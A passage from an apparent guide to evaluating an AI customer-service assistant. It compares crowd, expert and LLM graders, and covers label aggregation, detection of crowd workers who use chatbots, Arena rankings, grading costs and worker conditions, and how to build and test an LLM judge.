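| Fail | Pass | Fail | 124 | Fail | 79% |
| Fail | Pass | Pass | 105 | Pass | 62% |
| Pass | Fail | Fail | 20 | Fail | 36% |
| Pass | Fail | Pass | 24 | Pass | 20% |
| Pass | Pass | Fail | 250 | Pass | 4% |
| Pass | Pass | Pass | 366 | Pass | 2% |

The method changes the label of 125 replies. In this example, its labels are the same as Ana's, because she is much more reliable than the others. The retailer can still use the probabilities to decide which replies to send to the head of customer service, most obviously the 105 at 62% and the 20 at 36%.

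*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) explains that the method assumes workers behave consistently and that their errors are independent once the true label is fixed. If Ben and Cara misread the instructions in the same way, the method can rate them as accurate because they agree, and rate Ana as the bad grader. It also needs many labels from each worker, and most crowd workers don't stay long enough to provide them.

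A team with some expert labels can measure the workers' error rates directly. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, did this and used the rates to weight each worker's votes. Accuracy was higher than with a majority vote, by about 4 percentage points on one task and 3.4 on another.

### What researchers believed in 2008

The same study did a lot to make crowd labelling popular. Snow and colleagues collected ten labels per item for five language tasks and compared them with experts' labels. In one task, workers rated the emotions in news headlines from 0 to 100. A single worker was clearly worse than an expert, but the average of four workers' ratings matched the other experts' ratings about as well as one expert's did. The number of workers needed varied from two for anger to nine for surprise, and even ten fell slightly short for fear.

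In another task, workers had to decide which kind of president a text meant, such as the head of a company or of a country. The majority disagreed with the expert label in only one of 177 cases, and in that case the expert label was wrong. When workers judged whether one sentence followed from another, the combined answers of ten workers were 89.7% accurate, close to the 91% to 96% agreement between experts.

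These results were good evidence for the tasks Snow and colleagues chose. But the workers were labelling short texts, mostly by picking from a few fixed answers, rather than looking for mistakes in an AI system's output.

### What changed when machines wrote fluently

Three studies in 2021 showed how badly untrained graders could judge fluent machine text. The models in those studies are now very old, but the problems with the graders still matter.

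Karpinska and colleagues used 200 short story openings by people and 200 by GPT-2, a weak model even then. Three crowd workers rated each story from 1 to 5, and so did three English teachers. These are the average ratings:

| Graders | Coherence, human | Coherence, GPT-2 | Relevance to the prompt, human | Relevance to the prompt, GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crowd, one story at a time | 3.92 to 4.11 | 3.82 | 3.46 to 3.71 | 3.44 |
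| Crowd, both stories side by side | 3.83 | 3.39 | 3.49 | 2.70 |
| Teachers, one story at a time | 4.38 | 3.73 | 3.82 | 2.54 |

The ranges in the first row come from repeating the same task on three days with different workers. On the second day, the crowd even gave the human stories slightly lower marks for grammar than another group gave GPT-2's. Part of the problem was that each group saw only one kind of story and had nothing to compare it with. When workers saw both stories together, they noticed the difference. The teachers said they needed 10 to 20 stories to settle on a standard, which most crowd workers never reached.

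In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (2021), Clark, August and colleagues asked 780 crowd workers whether stories, news articles and recipes came from a person or a machine. The workers were right 57.9% of the time with GPT-2 and 49.9% with GPT-3, where guessing would give 50%. Giving another group three practice examples with explanations raised accuracy on GPT-3 only to 55%. Accuracy was this low even though the researchers had rejected 18.6% of participants across the experiments for poor answers.

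People may fail to recognise a machine's text simply because it is good, so that failure alone doesn't make them bad judges of quality. The workers' reasons are more worrying, because they mentioned spelling, grammar and style nearly twice as often as content, and different people cited the same features as evidence for opposite answers. Someone who judges the retailer's replies that way will pass a false promise if it is polite. The practice examples did help, since the share of reasons about content doubled.

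In the third study, *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021), Freitag, Foster and colleagues had professional translators regrade leading entries from the 2020 round of WMT, an annual translation competition. For Chinese to English, the competition's crowd workers had ranked a human translation last of nine, but the professionals ranked both human translations they graded above every machine translation.

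The competition's crowd had compared each translation with a reference translation instead of the Chinese original, so the method might have explained the result. But Freitag and colleagues also had a new crowd and a group of professionals use the same 0-to-6 scale. The professionals again ranked the human translations first and second, while the crowd ranked them second and seventh, so the choice of graders mattered too. The professionals had an advantage, though, because they gave three ratings per sentence and the crowd gave only one.

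Researchers and translators also made mistakes. In the competition's English-to-German evaluation, they ranked one of three human translations last of ten, while a crowd using the 0-to-6 scale ranked it fifth.

The older findings that supported crowd grading came from a time when machines made obvious mistakes. *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human-Machine Parity in Language Translation* (2020) warned that findings about old translation systems might not apply to better ones. A grader may need much more skill to notice that a fluent sentence is wrong than to notice a garbled one.

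Language models are now an alternative to crowds. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) reports a study in which 165 US crowd workers did text-labelling tasks, most of which came from 14 published papers. Language models agreed with the human coders more than the crowd did, on both easy and difficult tasks. The retailer should therefore try an LLM judge on simple questions before it hires a crowd, though it still needs some reliable human labels to check the judge.

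### Workers who use language models

A crowd worker can also paste the task into a chatbot and submit its answer. If the retailer then used those labels to test an LLM judge, it would partly be comparing one language model with another, and the judge would look better than it is.

For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (2026), Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers from crowds, 44 had noticed workers using language models. The most common signs were a typical AI writing style and unusually fast completion. Researchers who had seen the problem were probably more likely to respond, but some of the others may have missed it. Nine respondents said they had used AI to fill in parts of the survey.

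Velutharambath and colleagues also cite a 2023 estimate that 30–40% of crowd workers use language models to produce text, and a 2025 estimate that 34% of Prolific participants say they have used them for open-ended questions. Both concern written answers, so the retailer can't infer from them how many people would use a model to choose between "pass" and "fail". Workers save less effort by having a model choose a grade than by having it write a paragraph, but this use is harder to detect because a click has no writing style.

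Researchers try to prevent cheating with warnings, attention checks, disabled copy and paste, and text shown as images. These measures make cheating less convenient, but workers can get around all of them. Of the 41 researchers who had expected cheating and then saw it, ten had taken no precautions, and five of those hadn't known what to do.

*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for evaluating ratings without correct answers. A language model labels the same items as the workers, and the method then checks whether workers agree with each other in ways the model's labels can't explain.

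Suppose the model passes 100 of the retailer's replies. Ana and Ben each fail 20 of them, 15 of them in common, so they agree on 90 of the 100 replies. If the method instead compares Ana's label for one reply with Ben's label for a different one, they agree only about 68% of the time (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8). The 22-point difference suggests that both noticed something real that the model missed.

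Now suppose Cara copies the model and passes all 100 replies. She agrees with Ben on 80% of them, but her grade on one reply would also match his grade on a different reply 80% of the time, so her score is zero. The method does the same for the replies that the model failed and averages the results.

Zhang and colleagues tested this on two real datasets, one of offensive comments and one of preferences between chatbot answers. They replaced some workers with simulated cheaters who copied a model, answered at random or nearly always gave the most common answer. For the preference data, with GPT-4 as the copied model, a genuine worker scored higher than a cheater 85% of the time (chance is 50%), compared with 68% under the Dawid-Skene method. The advantage was smaller for the offensive comments, at 4 to 6 points.

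Dawid-Skene did worse as the number of copiers grew, because people who copy answers from the same model make the same mistakes, and the method assumes that errors are independent. Zhang and colleagues note that it can still do better when all the cheaters are random or biased clickers.

The new method works best if the team uses the same model as the cheaters, and it isn't designed for workers who form their own opinion and then combine it with the model's. An honest worker who agrees with the model on everything also gets a low score, and this will happen more often as models get better at grading. A low score is therefore a reason to look at someone's work, not proof of cheating.

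### Public preference voting

Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena), the website where visitors vote between two unnamed models' answers, relies on a crowd of unpaid users. The operators turn the votes into a score for each model, and the difference *d* between two scores predicts how often the higher-rated model wins:

probability of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400))

A model that leads another by 100 points beats it about 64% of the time. The score measures which answers Arena's visitors prefer on the questions they choose to ask. Visitors don't have to check whether an answer is correct, so a model can gain votes by sounding convincing.

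Critics often say that voters reward long answers with plenty of headings and lists. The operators responded with "style control", which estimates how much length and formatting affect votes and removes that effect from the scores. It can't correct for everything else that makes a wrong answer attractive, such as flattery.

Another criticism is that large companies can tune their models to the ranking. In April 2025, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick reached second place with a version that was tuned to voters' preferences and differed from the one Meta released. The operators said that Meta should have made this clearer, and they changed their rules. Later that month, *The Leaderboard Illusion*, a paper by researchers from Cohere and several universities, reported that Meta had privately tested 27 variants before releasing Llama 4. If a company tests 27 equally good variants and publishes only the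 best result, that result will be about two standard errors too high by luck alone. The operators replied that their rules for testing unreleased models were public, that any developer could take part and that the tests help developers find the version people like best. This reply addresses the concern about secrecy better than the one about statistical bias, although new votes after release should gradually correct a lucky score.

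Like a public benchmark, Arena's ranking can help the retailer choose which models to try, but it doesn't measure how well the assistant handles the retailer's own orders and policies. The retailer can't copy the approach on its own website because it has no users yet. It would also need nearly 800 votes to tell reliably that people prefer one version 55% of the time.

### Which early tasks suit a crowd

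A crowd is most useful early on when the answer is visible in the text, or when the team wants to know how ordinary people react. Some questions that sound easy are unsuitable for a crowd. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation methods, cites a study in which crowd workers had great difficulty judging whether a text was useful or repeated itself.

| Question about the assistant | Suitable for a crowd? | Reason |
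|---|---|---|
| Does it ask for something the customer has already provided? | Yes | The answer is in the conversation |
| Which of two apologies sounds warmer? | Yes, with several workers per pair | Workers are closer to ordinary customers than the developers are |
| Would a first-time customer understand the reply? | Yes | Workers don't know the refund policy by heart |
| Does the reply follow the refund policy? | Only with the relevant rule next to it | Otherwise workers will judge by how confident the reply sounds |
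| Where did a run of 40 steps go wrong? | No | It takes long reading and knowledge of the system |
| What kinds of failure does the assistant have? | No | Workers don't know what the product is supposed to do |

For the third question, the developers could ask workers to read a reply and then say when the refund will arrive. A wrong answer would show that the reply was unclear or that the worker hadn't read it. If several workers gave the same wrong answer, the reply would probably be at fault.

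The retailer has to answer the last question itself, by reading traces, before it knows what to ask a crowd.

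## What human evaluation costs in time, money and labour

The cost of a human evaluation depends mostly on how many judgements it needs and how long each one takes:

cost = rounds × (outputs × graders per output × minutes per output / 60 × hourly rate + fixed costs)

In one round, graders judge one version of the system. Fixed costs, which grow little or not at all with the number of outputs graded, include recruiting and training graders, writing guidelines and checking the quality of the labels.

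Suppose three of the retailer's support agents each grade the same 100 replies at three minutes per reply, and an hour of anyone's time costs the company 30 euros:

| Work | First round | Each later round |
|---|---|---|
| Grading (100 × 3 × 3 minutes) | 15 hours | 15 hours |
| Writing the guidelines | 9 hours | none |
| Training the three graders | 6 hours | none |
| Checking labels and settling disputes | 5 hours | 5 hours |
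| **Total** | **35 hours (1,050 euros)** | **20 hours (600 euros)** |

Grading takes up less than half of the first round. Ten rounds cost 6,450 euros, but the formula gives 10,500 euros if the retailer counts all 20 fixed hours in every round. The higher figure is realistic for a crowd study that recruits new workers each round. A panel that stays together learns the guidelines only once, although some of that cost recurs when the criteria change or a grader leaves.

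The time each grade takes is the hardest part to estimate. A grader may need half a minute for a short reply, while GDPval's experts needed over an hour for each comparison. The retailer should time a small batch before it plans a large one.

### Why the number of rounds matters most early on

Suppose the head of customer service grades 50 replies and spends five minutes on each, because she has to look up the order and the refund policy. The grading takes her 4 hours and 10 minutes, which is manageable before a launch. But early in a project, the developers may change the instructions or the search component twice a day. If she grades 50 replies after each of ten changes, she spends 41 hours and 40 minutes, more than a normal working week.

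A fair comparison takes longer, because she has to grade the old and new replies in one session. That doubles the time to 8 hours and 20 minutes per change. To detect a rise from 70% to 80%, she would need about 155 messages and 310 graded replies, which would take almost 26 hours. At that rate, she could test about three changes in two weeks.

The retailer therefore can't evaluate every change carefully. The 30-minute reading that Husain and Shankar recommend takes five hours for ten changes, and it is enough to catch obvious failures, such as the assistant starting to insult people. The team can save the larger comparison for changes that are hard to reverse, such as switching to another model. It could also test five changes together, but if the pass rate fell, it wouldn't know which one to undo.

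Developers also have to wait for the results. Donhauser and colleagues got labels from crowd workers within two days per study, while their students took several weeks. Even two days is too long for a team that wants to try something new every day.

### What it cost to grade translations at Yandex

*Beyond Prompts* (Popov, Bokhyan et al., 2026) gives unusually detailed figures for what different graders cost and how many errors they find. The researchers, most of whom work at the Russian technology company Yandex, built a family of LLM judges called ORBIT to mark errors in translations and compared it with people who did the same work.

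The researchers chose 300 difficult English passages from the WMT translation competition, each with two Russian translations that differed in quality. The translations were generally good enough to publish, so the graders were looking for subtle faults.

Three groups of people marked errors:

- **Experts** were professional translators who had passed an editing test and an interview. Three of them annotated each translation.
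- **Assessors** were native Russian speakers with advanced English but no training in translation. They got the same training materials as the experts but didn't have to pass the editing test.
- **Competition annotators** had already marked the translations for WMT, using a simpler procedure.

Experts and assessors gave each error a severity from 1 to 5 and scored the translation for accuracy and fluency. The experts saw both translations of a passage together. The assessors did the task once that way and once seeing one translation at a time.

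Since no list of the true errors existed, Popov and colleagues used the marks of two experts as the standard. They measured how well everyone else's marks, including the third expert's, matched those. Two marks counted as matching if they overlapped by at least one character.

| Grader | Share of errors found | Share of marks that matched an error | F1 | Share of serious errors found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
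| Expert | 46.8% | 44.3% | 45.5 | 65.3% |
| Assessor, both translations together | 39.3% | 47.1% | 42.8 | 55.7% |
| Assessor, one translation at a time | 31.8% | 46.4% | 37.7 | 49.8% |
| Competition annotator | 12.3% | 61.9% | 20.6 | 26.6% |
| ORBIT with one model | 51.5% | 46.2% | 48.7 | 74.7% |
| ORBIT with three models | 60.3% | 45.8% | 52.1 | 82.0% |

F1 combines the first two columns into one score, which is high only if both are high. Even an expert found fewer than half of the errors that another expert had marked. The competition annotators missed far more, and one likely reason is that they spent about 68 seconds on a translation, while the experts spent a median of 14 minutes. Their instructions were also different, so not all of the gap is due to haste.

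The one-model version of ORBIT in the table uses GPT-5.4. The larger version collects separate lists of errors from GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Claude then merges them.

Popov and colleagues calculated the cost of grading 10,000 translations from the hours that people actually worked. The minutes and hourly rates below follow from their totals:

| Grader | Hours | Cost | Minutes per translation | Cost per hour |
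|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | 3,542 | $48,920 | 21.3 | $13.81 |
| Assessor, both translations together | 1,625 | $6,500 | 9.8 | $4.00 |
| Assessor, one translation at a time | 1,717 | $6,865 | 10.3 | $4.00 |
| ORBIT with three models | – | $1,720 | – | – |
| ORBIT with one model | – | $85 | – | – |

These are the costs of a single grader per translation. Three experts for each, as in the study itself, would cost almost $147,000.

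An expert costs about seven and a half times as much as an assessor and finds more of the serious errors. The experts marked about 1.1 serious errors per translation, so 10,000 translations would contain roughly 11,000. The experts would find about 1,100 more of these than the assessors would, for an extra $42,420, or about $40 per additional error. That is worth paying for a contract or a medicine leaflet, but probably not for social media posts.

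### How far the savings depend on wages

*Beyond Prompts* reports in its abstract that ORBIT costs roughly a twentieth as much as expert annotation. Its detailed figures give a ratio of 28 for the three-model version ($48,920 / $1,720). The ratio depends mainly on what the experts earn. At $100 an hour, the same 3,542 hours of expert work would cost $354,200, and the ratio would rise to about 206 with no change to ORBIT.

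The published wages aren't entirely clear either. According to the paper's ethics statement, experts earned about twice as much per hour as assessors, but the totals work out to about three and a half times as much. A team in another country should therefore estimate its costs from the study's hours and its own wages.

The median time per translation was 14 minutes for experts and 5 for assessors, but the total time works out at an average of 21 and nearly 10 minutes. A few difficult translations or interruptions can raise the average far above the median. A manager who planned the assessors' work using the 5-minute median would have set aside only about half the hours they needed.

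The $1,720 covers only the fees for running the models. To test ORBIT, Popov and colleagues also needed three expert annotations for each of 600 translations. Each annotation took 21 minutes, for a total of nearly 640 hours. At Yandex's rates, this cost about $8,800, five times as much as running the evaluator on 10,000 translations. The evaluator saves money only if it later replaces enough human grading to cover these costs.

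Cheaper human labels might have made the evaluator worse. In an earlier test with GPT-5.2, Popov and colleagues added human-annotated examples to the model's instructions. Examples from the competition annotators lowered its F1 from 39.3 to 37.0. Two examples that several experts had annotated together, chosen to cover many kinds of error, raised it to 44.8.

ORBIT's scores support the claim that it finds errors about as well as an expert, but it was less reliable at comparing translations. When deciding which of two translations had fewer or less serious errors, the third expert matched the other experts 75.3% of the time, the three-model version 69.3% and the assessors 68.0%. Experts also scored slightly higher than the single-model versions under a stricter matching rule that considers how closely the marked words coincide, as the single-model versions tended to mark longer stretches of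 text.

Results also varied across languages. For English-to-Chinese translation, only 9% of the three-model version's marks matched the human annotation, compared with 18% for a second human annotator. The annotators had marked relatively few errors, so some of the evaluator's extra marks may have been real errors that they missed.

### Prices for other graders

In the study by Donhauser and colleagues, having three crowd workers give a sentence simple labels cost about 41 pence, or 14 pence per label, including the platform's fees. The workers earned £9 an hour, in line with Prolific's recommendation. The price was also low for the harder version of the task, but workers agreed so little on it that many of the labels were of limited use.

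A model isn't always much cheaper than a human grader. Donhauser and colleagues estimated that GPT-5.2 Pro, an expensive commercial model, would cost about 36 US cents per sentence with a long prompt. A small model on their own hardware would cost a quarter of a cent.

In *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, crowd workers cost $40.98 per 100 labels and local students cost $68.75. The students were right 80.8% of the time and the crowd workers 68.5%, but there were only seven students and the difference could be chance. If everyone's labels count, 100 correct labels cost $59.82 from the crowd workers and $85.13 from the students.

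The study also gives a price of $93.33 per 100 usable crowd labels. By the same method, the students' usable labels would have cost about $240 per 100, so comparing the crowd's $93.33 with the students' lower price is unfair to the crowd. To select usable labels, the study excluded people who did worse than chance on four questions that required them to look up the original discussion, then kept only the more accurate half of the rest. That left 18 of the 41 crowd workers but only two of the seven students.

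Some of the "wrong" labels were also useful. The instructions classed "they" as plural when it referred to words such as "everyone" or "no one", but many participants chose another category. The researcher learned from their comments that the categories were inconsistent and revised them. The best language model was right 94.5% of the time, compared with 86.2% for a majority vote of the students and the crowd workers who had listed English as a skill. But language models mostly applied the inconsistent rule as written. A team that compared only the price per correct label would overlook the participants' help in finding the inconsistency.

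Specialists cost much more. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) cites a rate of up to $500 an hour for oncologists who label medical data. At that rate, a label that takes five minutes costs about $42, roughly 200 times the price of the German crowd labels. Some medical tasks take several hours, so a single judgement can cost over $1,000.

Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) reports that lawyers, programmers, bankers and journalists can earn $150 an hour or more for training and evaluating AI models through platforms such as Mercor, Surge and Outlier. These rates are at the top of the market, and Bianet describes the work as precarious even for the most qualified people.

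### What the work costs graders

Low prices can mean that workers bear part of the cost. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA) and the advocacy organisation TechEquity, draws on a survey of 160 data workers in the United States and 15 interviews. These workers train, test and maintain AI systems, often for contractors of large technology companies, and some rate search results. AWU-CWA represents workers at Alphabet, Google's parent company, and at its contractors. It is part of the Communications Workers of America, a US trade union.

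The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. One in four relied on public assistance, mostly for food or medical care, and 86% worried about meeting their financial responsibilities. Only 23% had health insurance through their employer.

Two thirds of the workers surveyed spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid for time when no tasks were available. For someone with the median pay and hours, three unpaid hours of waiting a week reduce the real wage from $15 to about $13.60 an hour, and eight reduce it to about $11.80. AWU-CWA and TechEquity also describe unpaid training, and a client who looks only at the official hourly rate will miss both kinds of unpaid time.

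Of the respondents whose tasks came with an estimated completion time, more than half felt that it was often too short for accurate work. And 87% said they regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. Both problems also harm the client, because a hurried grader who doesn't understand the criteria will miss faults.

A client can easily set the price of a task too low by basing it on the median time. In Yandex's figures, the assessors' median time was 5 minutes per task, but the average was almost 10. A company that wanted to pay $15 an hour and used the median would pay $1.25 per task, and the average worker would earn less than $8 an hour. If the retailer pays by the task, it should use the average time from its pilot and include the time people need to read the instructions.

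Some of the work involves harmful content, and AWU-CWA and TechEquity report that workers have little or no access to mental health benefits. The retailer's conversations about kettles are mostly harmless, but angry customers can be abusive or threatening. The company can warn graders about this and let them skip a conversation without losing pay.

The report also shows that people take these jobs because they value choosing their hours and working from home, which can matter a great deal to someone with a disability or a child to look after. A client could offer that flexibility and still pay for training and waiting time.

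A union and an advocacy organisation have an interest in showing that conditions are bad, and the survey and interviews record only the workers' side. The percentages are imprecise because only 160 people responded, and those with complaints may have been more likely to respond. But low pay, idle time and poor training came up often enough that a team should ask its supplier about them before signing a contract.

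### Where a team can save

The retailer can save time by ending a bad round early. If the first ten replies after a change all contain the same new fault, the head of customer service needn't read the other 40. If the first replies look good, she should still read all 50, since a lucky run of passes can make a poor version seem ready.

Grading two outputs together can also help. In the study by Popov and colleagues, assessors who saw both translations of a passage spent slightly less time on each one and found 39.3% of the errors instead of 31.8%. The second translation probably helped them notice errors in the first. The retailer could show the old and new replies side by side, unlabelled.

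Cheaper graders could also read every reply and pass only the suspicious ones to an expert. This works for faults that most people notice, but the assessors missed 44% of the serious translation errors even in the better format. If the retailer's junior staff missed false promises at that rate, the head of customer service would never see many of the worst replies.

A team can also choose more carefully which outputs people label. Unell and colleagues developed a method for teams that want to know how closely an LLM judge agrees with people but can't afford many human labels:

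1. The judge and several other language models score all the outputs.
2. A program measures how closely the judge agrees with the other models over the whole set.
3. The program draws 20 random samples of the size that the team can afford to label. It picks the one in which the judge's agreement with the other models is closest to the figure for the whole set.
4. People label only that sample, and the team uses it to estimate the judge's agreement with people.

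The method assumes that if a sample is typical of how the models agree with each other, it is also typical of how the judge agrees with people. Across 15 sets of human ratings, it needed an average of 32.5% fewer labels than random sampling to reach the same accuracy. In a medical example, 25 labels were as good as 50, which would save $1,041.67 at five minutes per label and $500 an hour.

The benefit is much less certain for a single project. In individual trials, the method gave a better estimate than a random sample only 53.8% of the time. A hospital that evaluates judges every month could expect to save money over the year, but the retailer, which might do this once, can't rely on a sample cut by a third to be just as accurate.

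### Showing graders a model's suggestions

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* tested, with 410 crowd workers, whether people work faster when a language model labels each output first and they only have to correct it. The researchers preregistered the experiment, meaning they recorded their hypotheses before collecting the data. They had expected the suggestions to save time.

The workers read excerpts from community conversations, most of them about the COVID-19 pandemic and vaccination in New York, and chose which themes applied, such as whether a speaker got vaccinated because of family, a doctor or data. One group worked without help. The others saw suggestions from GPT-4 as text, as text that named AI as the source, or as answers already highlighted on the screen. Five people labelled each of 200 excerpts in every condition.

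| Condition | Average time per excerpt | Share of GPT-4's labels that a majority of workers also chose |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 54 seconds | 40% |
| Suggestions, in the three formats | 66 to 79 seconds | 81% to 87% |

The groups with suggestions may have taken longer because they had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. So the experiment doesn't prove that suggestions slow people down, but it gives no sign that they save time. The researchers found the same pattern with suggestions from another model, Llama 3.1, and with conversations from Boston.

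GPT-4's suggestions had a large effect on the labels. Without them, the majority of workers found only four excerpts in which someone had based a decision on data. With the suggestions shown as text, they found 19. Someone who used those labels to study why people got vaccinated would have reached a different conclusion.

The workers failed the comprehension questions about as often with suggestions as without, so they hadn't simply stopped paying attention. Most of the groups with suggestions felt more confident in their answers. Telling them that the suggestions came from AI made little difference.

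This is a serious problem if a team wants to use the labels to test the same model. The same GPT-4 answers had an average F1 of 0.47 when scored against labels from people who had worked alone, and 0.79 when scored against labels from people who had seen GPT-4's suggestions as text.

Agreement between workers also became misleading. All five chose the same label as GPT-4 for 8% of its suggestions when they worked without seeing them, and for 38% when the suggestions were already highlighted. The workers agreed partly because they had all seen the same suggestion, but a team might take the increase as a sign of clear criteria.

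GPT-4's labels weren't necessarily worse than the crowd's. Even without suggestions, the workers often disagreed about these themes, so their majority vote was an uncertain standard. A current model might make better suggestions than GPT-4, which is old, but the test still wouldn't be independent. To find out whether a model can recognise a patronising reply, the retailer needs the opinion of someone who hasn't seen the model's answer.

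Experts may resist suggestions more than crowd workers do. In a smaller trial by Popov and colleagues, expert translators marked errors on their own, then revised their work after reading ORBIT's report. The average number of marks rose from 5.6 to 7.0 per translation, while ORBIT had marked 8.1. The experts also lowered their accuracy scores from 76.6 to 72.3 out of 100, towards ORBIT's 60.2. They didn't accept everything in the report, but the trial can't show whether their revised marks and scores were better. The experts might also have found some of the extra errors just by rereading the translations.

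The order of work in that trial would suit the retailer. If the head of customer service records her own grade before she sees the model's, the team keeps an independent label and she can still correct something she overlooked. This won't save her any time on those replies, so the retailer should do it only with a sample.

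## Building an automated evaluator from human judgements

An automated evaluator that judged replies the way the retailer's head of customer service does would let the developers test every change on hundreds of conversations without waiting for her. She would still have to supply labels for building the evaluator and a separate set for testing it. *AI Evals* describes how to build and test such an evaluator for one failure mode at a time.

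### Choosing a failure mode

In the developer's first 30 traces, the assistant's most common failure was asking for something the customer had already provided. The simplest fix is to change the instructions, since many teams find that their system ignores a preference they never wrote down. *AI Evals* advises building an LLM judge only for a failure that persists after such fixes and that the team expects to keep working on. Suppose the retailer tells the assistant to check the conversation before asking for anything, and the repeated questions become rarer but don't stop.

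The team should then ask whether code can detect the failure. Code can catch false refund confirmations by looking for the refund in the database whenever the assistant marks a case as refunded. To test this code, the developers need one case that should pass and one that should fail for each condition in the rule, plus awkward cases such as a partial refund, rather than 100 labels. Anthropic recommends checking the result rather than the exact sequence of steps, because agents often find valid routes that the developers didn't expect.

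Code is much worse at recognising a repeated question. A customer may write that she bought "the blue one for my mum's birthday", and the assistant may then ask what colour it was. Spotting the fault requires understanding both messages, so the retailer needs an LLM judge.

### Collecting and splitting the labels

The head of customer service labels 200 conversations, of which 100 contain a repeated question and 100 don't. For each one she answers only that question, and she doesn't see any model's opinion first. The developers then divide the conversations into three sets:

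| Set | Conversations | With the failure | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt examples | 40 | 20 | The developers put a few of them in the judge's prompt |
| Development set | 80 | 40 | They compare the judge's verdicts with hers after each revision |
| Test set | 80 | 40 | They use it once, when they have finished revising |

*AI Evals* puts 10–20% of the human-graded conversations in the set used for examples and 40–45% in each of the other two sets. Each of the larger sets should contain 30 to 50 conversations of each kind. If one customer's complaint runs over several conversations, they should all go into the same set, or the test will include cases the developers have already studied.

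Finding 100 failures can be hard. If one conversation in six contains a repeated question, the expert has to read about 600 random conversations, and if only 3% do, more than 3,300. Teams therefore search for likely cases, such as conversations in which the customer writes "I already told you". But a search finds the most obvious failures, and a judge tested only on those will look better than it is. The retailer should also include every failure the expert found by reading at random.

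### Writing the judge's prompt

The first version of the prompt could contain:

- one question, whether the assistant asked for something the customer had already provided
- the expert's definition of a fail, in her own words
- two or three examples of each verdict, with her reasons
- the conversation itself, without the refund policy or other material that has no bearing on the question
- the permitted answers, which are "pass", "fail" and "unknown"

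Anthropic suggests the third answer so that a judge without enough information doesn't have to invent a verdict. Irrelevant material can make a judge less accurate, so *AI Evals* recommends removing one piece at a time to see whether agreement with the human labels changes. It also recommends starting with a very capable model and trying cheaper ones once the prompt works.

The wording of the verdict needs care too. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, describe a criterion that a response met only if it did not ask follow-up questions. When they tested it on a response that consisted entirely of follow-up questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 correctly explained that the response failed, but gave the verdict "met". It is safer to ask the evaluator "Did the assistant ask again?" than "Did the assistant avoid asking again?"

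### Studying the disagreements

Suppose the first version catches 25 of the 40 failures in the development set and passes 38 of the 40 good conversations. The developers read the 15 failures it missed:

- In seven, the customer had attached a photo, but the judge had received only the text. The developers add a list of attachments.
- In four, the assistant asked the customer to confirm a postcode, and the definition didn't cover this. The expert decides that reading a postcode back is fine but asking the customer to type it again is a fail.
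- In three, the customer had given the information many messages earlier. The developers tell the judge to list everything the customer has provided before it decides.
- In one, the expert had made a mistake, and she corrects the label.

Programs such as GEPA can revise a prompt automatically by trying many changes and keeping those that bring the verdicts closer to the labels. But *AI Evals* advises reading some of the disagreements first. Rewording the prompt would not have helped the judge with photos it couldn't see, and a program would have favored changes that reproduced the expert's mistake.

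After the expert settles the rule about postcodes, she must also apply it to the test set. She should do this without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the developers should not look at the test conversations.

### The final test

With the corrected label, the development set contains 39 failures and 41 good conversations. After three revisions, the judge catches 36 of the failures and passes 38 of the good conversations. The developers now run it on the test set:

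| | Judge fails it | Judge passes it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Expert fails it** | 34 | 6 | 40 |
| **Expert passes it** | 4 | 36 | 40 |

The true positive rate is the share of real failures that the judge flags, here 34/40, or 85%. The true negative rate is the share of good conversations that it passes, here 36/40, or 90%. Each rate is based on only 40 conversations, so the true positive rate could plausibly be from 71% to 93%, and the true negative rate from 77% to 96%.

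Both rates are lower than on the development set. The developers may have fitted the prompt too closely to the conversations they studied, although differences this small could easily be chance.

The developers should run this test only once, because the best score from several tests is likely to be partly luck. If they tried five prompts on the test set, each with a real true positive rate of 85%, the best of the five would score about 91% or 92% on average. If the judge isn't good enough, they can revise it, but they need new labels for the next final test.

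A single agreement figure can't replace the two rates. If 3% of conversations contain a failure, a judge that passes everything agrees with the expert 97% of the time and is useless. The two rates also let the team work out what the judge will do in practice, where failures are much less common than in the test set. For 1,000 conversations:

| Share with a repeated question | Failures caught | Failures missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
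|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17% | 145 | 25 | 83 | 64% |
| 3% | 26 | 4 | 97 | 21% |

As the assistant improves, most of the failures the judge flags become false positives, even though the judge hasn't changed. The failure rate it reports is also misleading, because it would be about 12% when the real rate is 3%. A team can correct the reported rate using a small sample of human grades.

Which rate matters more depends on the failure. The retailer could lose a customer if the judge misses a false promise about money, so it might accept many false alarms to catch nearly all such promises. For repeated questions, it might prefer a judge that misses a few but wastes less of the expert's time on false alarms.

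### Why each failure mode gets its own judge

*AI Evals* says the most common mistake with LLM judges is making one judge look for too many kinds of error at once. If a single judge covered all five of the retailer's failure modes and agreed with the expert 88% of the time, the developers wouldn't know whether it had missed every false promise. If that judge gave the assistant a low score, they also wouldn't know what to fix. Anthropic likewise recommends a separate judge for each dimension of quality.

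A test with planted errors gives some support for this advice. In *Iterated creation, grading, and revision of data science projects by language models*, Alexander (2026) made seven copies of a finished data analysis, each with one fault added. Seven language models marked every copy three times against a 26-item rubric. The original scored 95% on average, while the copy with a wrong headline result and the copy whose software tests didn't test anything each scored 92%. Only the use of invented data had a large effect, lowering the average to 14%, and the rubric had an explicit rule that gave the whole project a score of zero for that fault.

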